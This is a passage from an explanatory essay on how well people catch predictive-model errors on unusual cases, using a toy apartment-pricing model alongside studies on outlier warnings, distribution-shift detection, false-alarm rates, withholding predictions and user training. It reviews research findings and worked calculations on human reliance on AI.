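The screeners' biggest advantage was probably that the errors they faced came from wrong inputs. The families were not necessarily unusual, and the model might have scored them well with the right inputs. A similar error on a property website would be listing a two-bathroom home as having no bathrooms and pricing it $700,000 lower as a result. Anyone who knew the neighbourhood could correct that price by valuing the home in the normal way. With the one-bedroom apartment, every input is correct, and there is no second set of records to check the model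 against. The person has to judge a combination of features that few people have ever priced.

The Allegheny results are encouraging about experienced staff who can check a model's inputs, but they are weak evidence about whether people notice a model's errors on unusual cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared wrong scores with right ones rather than unusual families with typical ones. They also ask whether screeners who start work after the tool arrives will read the records as carefully as those who learned the job without it. They suggest that displaying the inputs might have revealed the false zeros, but might also have led screeners to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

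An experiment with archived calls could separate these explanations. Screeners would judge typical families with correct scores, typical families whose scores came from corrupted inputs, and unusual families whose scores came from correct inputs but later proved misleading. Half of the screeners would have learned the job before the tool was introduced and half afterwards, and some in each half would see no scores. If the experienced screeners corrected the scores that came from corrupted inputs but not the misleading scores for unusual families, access to the right records would explain their success better than a general ability to recognise when a model is wrong.

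## Warnings and other aids

Call screeners could check a doubtful score against the family's records, but someone pricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms has nothing similar to check a prediction against. A message that the apartment is unlike those in the training data might help this person. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested such messages in the last two experiments of *Warnings and Endorsements*.

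### Warnings and endorsements

Their warning alerts participants when a case's feature values are outliers, and their endorsement alerts them when the values are inliers. The researchers measured how far participants' final predictions were from the optimal one:

| Messages | Average reduction in distance from the optimal prediction |
|---|---|
| Warnings | 35% |
| Endorsements | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

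If warnings removed 35% of the distance and endorsements then removed 28% of the rest, the total reduction would be 53%. The actual figure is close to that, so each message seems to add something that the other doesn't. This is a little surprising, because someone who gets a warning with every outlier could work out that a case without one is typical. Perhaps people don't draw that conclusion, or perhaps a second message helps just by reminding them that there are two kinds of case.

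The messages probably don't solve the whole problem. In the first experiment, seeing a mixture of cases put people 143% to 176% farther from the optimal prediction than seeing only one kind of case. If the two messages together cut the mixed group's distance by 49%, that group would still be 24% to 41% farther away. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two experiments.

A warning about a particular case also differs from a general reminder that AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that a general warning makes people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But such a warning applies equally to every apartment, so it could lead people to lower every price by the same amount. The red message in the fourth apartment experiment was more specific than either kind of warning, because it named the odd combination of bedrooms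 and bathrooms.

### Cases just outside the range

A warning that either appears or doesn't can mislead people about cases near the dividing line. The largest of the twenty typical apartments has 1,990 square feet, so apartments of 2,000 and 9,000 square feet are both outside the range. For the first, the formula adds only $10,000 for the extra 10 square feet and is probably about as accurate as it is within the range. For the second, it could be off by millions. If both get the same warning, someone might make a large correction to the smaller apartment's price, which needs almost none.

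DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues included cases only marginally outside the range ("fringeliers") in their third experiment, and found that warnings and endorsements still worked. The messages therefore seem to help even without a clear gap between typical and unusual cases.

A system that checked only the range of each feature would miss the odd combination in the real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. It would endorse the model's prediction, which overpriced the apartment by 83%, and so falsely reassure people about one of the model's worst errors.

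### How software would judge the apartment

Researchers can decide in advance which cases in an experiment are unusual, but a property website would need software to identify them. Several methods can do this, and they treat the invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet quite differently.

A range check flags the apartment, because none of the twenty typical apartments has more than two bathrooms. This is partly luck, because if the training data included even one family apartment with three bathrooms, every feature would be in range and no warning would appear.

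The three-bathroom apartment's Mahalanobis distance from the twenty, based on bedrooms and bathrooms, is 5.38, but the software also needs a cut-off. If the counts followed a two-dimensional bell curve, 5% of apartments would be farther than 2.45 from the centre and 1% would be farther than 3.03. The three-bathroom apartment would get a warning with either cut-off, while the real two-bathroom apartment, at 2.59, would get one only with the 2.45 cut-off. The software must also read the number of bedrooms, even if the price formula ignores it.

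A density score estimates how common such apartments are in the training data. The simplest version counts them. None of the twenty has one bedroom and more than one bathroom, so the count is zero and the software issues a warning. With hundreds of features, almost every case is unique, so software has to approximate. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then rebuilds the row from them. For ordinary apartments, one number for overall size might be enough to rebuild the bedroom and bathroom counts fairly well. For the unusual apartment, the network might produce two bedrooms and two bathrooms, and the poor match would trigger the warning.

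Software can also use the model's own uncertainty. For a linear regression, the width of the interval around a prediction is proportional to

√(1 + h), where h = 1/n + D² / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of training cases, D is the Mahalanobis distance, and h is the leverage. If we fit a regression on bedrooms and bathrooms to the twenty apartments, the average leverage is 0.15 and the three-bathroom apartment's is 1.57, so its interval is about 50% wider than a typical one. With 500 sales that followed the same pattern, its interval would be only about 3% wider. More data would make the weights more precise, but the regression would still add the same amount for a bathroom in a tiny apartment as in a large one, so the predicted price could be just as wrong as before despite the narrower interval.

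Yes/no models can even become more confident on strange cases. Imagine a model that predicts whether an apartment will sell for more than $1 million, using

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = (formula's price − $1,000,000) / $200,000

The model gives the 726-square-foot apartment a 29% chance of selling for more than $1 million if it has one bathroom, 93% if it has three, and more than 99.99% if it has ten. A warning that appears only when the model's confidence is low would therefore never appear for the apartment with ten bathrooms.

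### Unusual patients

The problem occurs in models trained on medical records as well as in toy models. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether uncertainty could identify unusual patients in intensive care. It used two American data sets, one with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and the other with 38,072 stays at other hospitals. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using 588 features calculated from the first 48 hours of each stay.

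The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would give a randomly chosen unfamiliar record a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In one test, they multiplied a random feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty machine or typing error might. Most methods scored well below 0.5 because they typically gave the corrupted records lower uncertainty than the originals, and their scores fell further as the multiplier grew. Averaging several neural networks usually didn't help. The two density methods, one of them an autoencoder, did detect the corrupted values.

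Real groups of patients were harder to detect. Ulmer and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training data, such as patients with epilepsy or patients admitted for planned treatment, and tested whether the methods recognised that group as new. Even the density methods reliably detected only newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. The researchers suggest that patients in the other groups may be scattered among the remaining patients, even though many of their features differ on average. A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is easier to detect because so few apartments are similar to it.

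The study also shows that a method can detect unfamiliar cases without detecting bad predictions. The density methods were best at telling the two hospital data sets apart, but the mortality models transferred well from one to the other, so a warning that the data were unfamiliar would have been correct but misleading about the predictions. The methods could barely identify emergency admissions in the Boston data as unfamiliar, so doctors would have had no warning that the models were worse at predicting deaths among these patients. The models scored 0.71 to 0.74 on them, compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients in general, where the score is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

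### Harmful and harmless shifts

Later monitors are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift does harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CALD for two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. Both are neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables. To make predictions for a new table, they read its training rows and do not need to be retrained.

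CALD compares a batch of new cases, whose outcomes are not yet known, with a small set of familiar cases whose outcomes are known. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to keep predicting the familiar cases correctly while changing its predictions for the new ones. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict, and the error on the familiar cases stays high. If the new cases are different, the network can change its predictions for them without losing much accuracy on the familiar ones. An unusually low error on the familiar cases therefore triggers an alarm. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times with batches that had not shifted to learn what error is normal.

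They tested CALD on 14 data sets, half of which came from images or text that other networks had turned into rows of numbers. These are the results for the seven ordinary tables:

| Data set | Change in accuracy after the shift | Alarms from Mahalanobis distance | Alarms from CALD with TabPFN | Alarms from CALD with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
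| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables income | −3.1 | 88% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues count only the last two shifts as harmful. The Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly everything, including the income data on which accuracy improved. CALD was more selective, but it avoided a false alarm with both models on only one of the five harmless shifts. Its best results on harmful shifts came mostly from the images and text. For these tests, the researchers chose one of CALD's settings using known shifted data, which a court or hospital wouldn't have, though they report similar average performance with a fixed setting.

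They also argue that no monitor of this kind can be perfect. A shift does harm when it brings in more cases that the model gets wrong, and nobody can be sure which cases those are without knowing the outcomes. A shift toward cases the model gets right may change the inputs just as much.

CALD checks batches of 128 cases, not single rows. It might alert a court to a change after the court began to handle defendants under 25. If one apartment with three bathrooms arrived among 127 ordinary ones, even a correct alarm wouldn't show which listing to check. Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD only on models that predict categories, so how well it works for price predictions is unknown.

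### False alarms

Even a good detector will produce mostly false warnings if unusual cases are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 apartments are unusual, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Typical | 49 | 931 | 980 |
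| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 27% of the warnings are correct. About one user in five would find nothing unusual in the first five flagged apartments, and could reasonably stop reading the warnings before reaching a correct one. For half of the warnings to be correct, the detector would have to flag at most 1.8% of typical apartments while still catching 90% of the unusual ones.

The model can also predict the price of an unusual apartment well. If it is badly wrong about only half of the unusual ones, about 9 of the 67 warnings, or 13%, appear beside a badly wrong price. A user who checks the warnings against later sale prices would then trust them even less than one would expect from the 27%.

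How people respond to warnings matters as much as how often the warnings are right. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a model's prices are $300,000 too high for unusual apartments and $20,000 too high for typical ones. Someone who takes $20,000 off every price is right about the typical apartments and leaves the unusual ones $280,000 too high. If they then take $300,000 off every flagged price instead, the error shrinks by $280,000 for each of the 18 unusual apartments but grows by the same amount for each of the 49 typical ones, so the total error rises by $8.7 million. A smaller cut would add less error, but any cut above $20,000 that ignores the listing makes more prices worse than it makes better.

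The same warnings are useful if they only prompt people to look. Reading 67 listings carefully is much less work than reading 1,000, and those 67 would include 18 of the 20 unusual apartments. False alarms would be quicker to dismiss if each warning gave the reason the software flagged the apartment. A user can check "No apartment in our data has one bedroom and three bathrooms" in a few seconds, but has to search for the reason behind "this case is an outlier."

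### Withholding the prediction

A website could also hide the model's price for flagged apartments, so that it can't pull anyone's estimate upward. The drawback is that people lose a useful price whenever the warning is false. In the first apartment experiment, having a model reduced people's average error by $94,000 on typical apartments and increased it by an amount L on the one-bedroom with two bathrooms. With the detector above, hiding flagged prices reduces the total error only if

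18 × L > 49 × $94,000

L would have to be more than about $256,000 for withholding to be worthwhile. The earlier rough estimate of L, which also used an invented number, was only $113,000, so withholding would probably do more harm than good with this detector. A stricter detector that caught 14 of the 20 unusual apartments and flagged only 10 typical ones would lower the threshold to about $67,000, and withholding would then probably be worthwhile.

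McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) allow for giving no recommendation in their theory of how algorithms should advise people, which they apply to an online experiment that simulates hiring. A related approach, learning to defer, passes a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the model. Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that this depends on the model's ability to estimate its own certainty, which distribution shifts impair. The system's decisions about when to defer are therefore likely to be worst when many unfamiliar cases arrive.

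A milder option is to show a less precise score. Hoong, a researcher at Harvard, describes a randomised experiment in which loan specialists saw either no AI score, an exact risk score or a coarser version of it. The specialists made better decisions with the coarser version than with the exact score or with the application alone. This is good evidence from people who know the work, on a tabular task, but the experiment compared decisions across loan applications in general, so it doesn't show what happens with unusual applicants.

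### Showing confidence

A low confidence score marks a prediction as doubtful without hiding it. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) based the score on how far an input was from the training data. Their models used photographs of skin, recordings of breathing and measurements of movement. One model classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, a type of skin mark. In most cases, the best detectors recognised unfamiliar inputs with more than 95% accuracy. In a user study, the score helped participants trust only high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones.

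These results are more encouraging than those from intensive care, but some of the inputs were much easier to recognise as unusual. A face looks little like a close-up of a mole, whereas an emergency patient's record has the same 588 features as any other patient's. Even a clear, persuasive display can mislead people if the score it shows is high for the wrong cases.

Experts may also gain little from alerts about confidence. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) tested alerts that told radiologists when an AI's confidence was unusually high or low. It found no evidence that the alerts changed the joint accuracy of radiologists and AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. The alerts may have added little because the scores they marked were already very high or very low. The radiologists' first answers were also right on average.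 The radiologists showed no significant preference for the version with alerts (p = 0.44). The study suggests trying the alerts on cases that experts consider difficult.

### Changing what people know

Some aids don't need a detector. Asking people for their own estimate before they see the model takes some time, but it seems to have removed the formula's harm in the third apartment experiment. Hiding the formula until someone asks for it might also help, but this hasn't been tested on unusual cases.

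Similar past cases give people something to compare with a new case. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues compared examples with feature-based explanations in two prediction tasks. The feature-based explanations didn't improve decisions, and they made people rely more on the AI when it was wrong. People made better decisions with examples than with feature-based explanations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how people use their intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI's limits when deciding whether to override a prediction. *Comparables XAI* found, using tabular data that included house prices, that similar cases can also show people which way to correct a prediction. But a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms may have no close matches, so software that shows examples should also show how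 much they differ from the new case.

Teaching people about machine learning is another possibility. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how such teaching affects laypeople's reliance on models. A tutorial could explain that a model is less trustworthy on cases unlike its training data, which would help someone who sees the three bathrooms but assumes that the model has allowed for them. A court official would also need a description of the training data to learn that it contains nobody under 25.

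The main test of whether people learn more from finding a model's faults themselves had disappointing results. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that influenced its advice. Some participants first practised on eight reviews, correcting the highlights and deciding whether the advice was right before learning the answers. The AI's advice was correct for half of the practice reviews and 80% of those in the main task.

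The practice made people rely on the AI less, without helping them judge its accuracy or rely on it more appropriately. He and colleagues think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. They had deliberately made the AI less accurate on the practice reviews to encourage a critical attitude, not to teach people how accurate it was. But people who see a model fail half the time, with no obvious pattern to the failures, have good reason to trust all its advice less.

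Practice with apartments could help people learn a pattern in the model's errors. They could price twenty apartments and see the sale price after each one. Ten would be ordinary apartments on which the model does well, and ten would have too many bathrooms for their size, though the model would price some of these correctly. If people then corrected the model's prices by more on new apartments with odd layouts, without moving farther from its prices on ordinary ones, they would have learned when to doubt it. The study by He and colleagues used text, and nobody seems to have run this test with tabular predictions.
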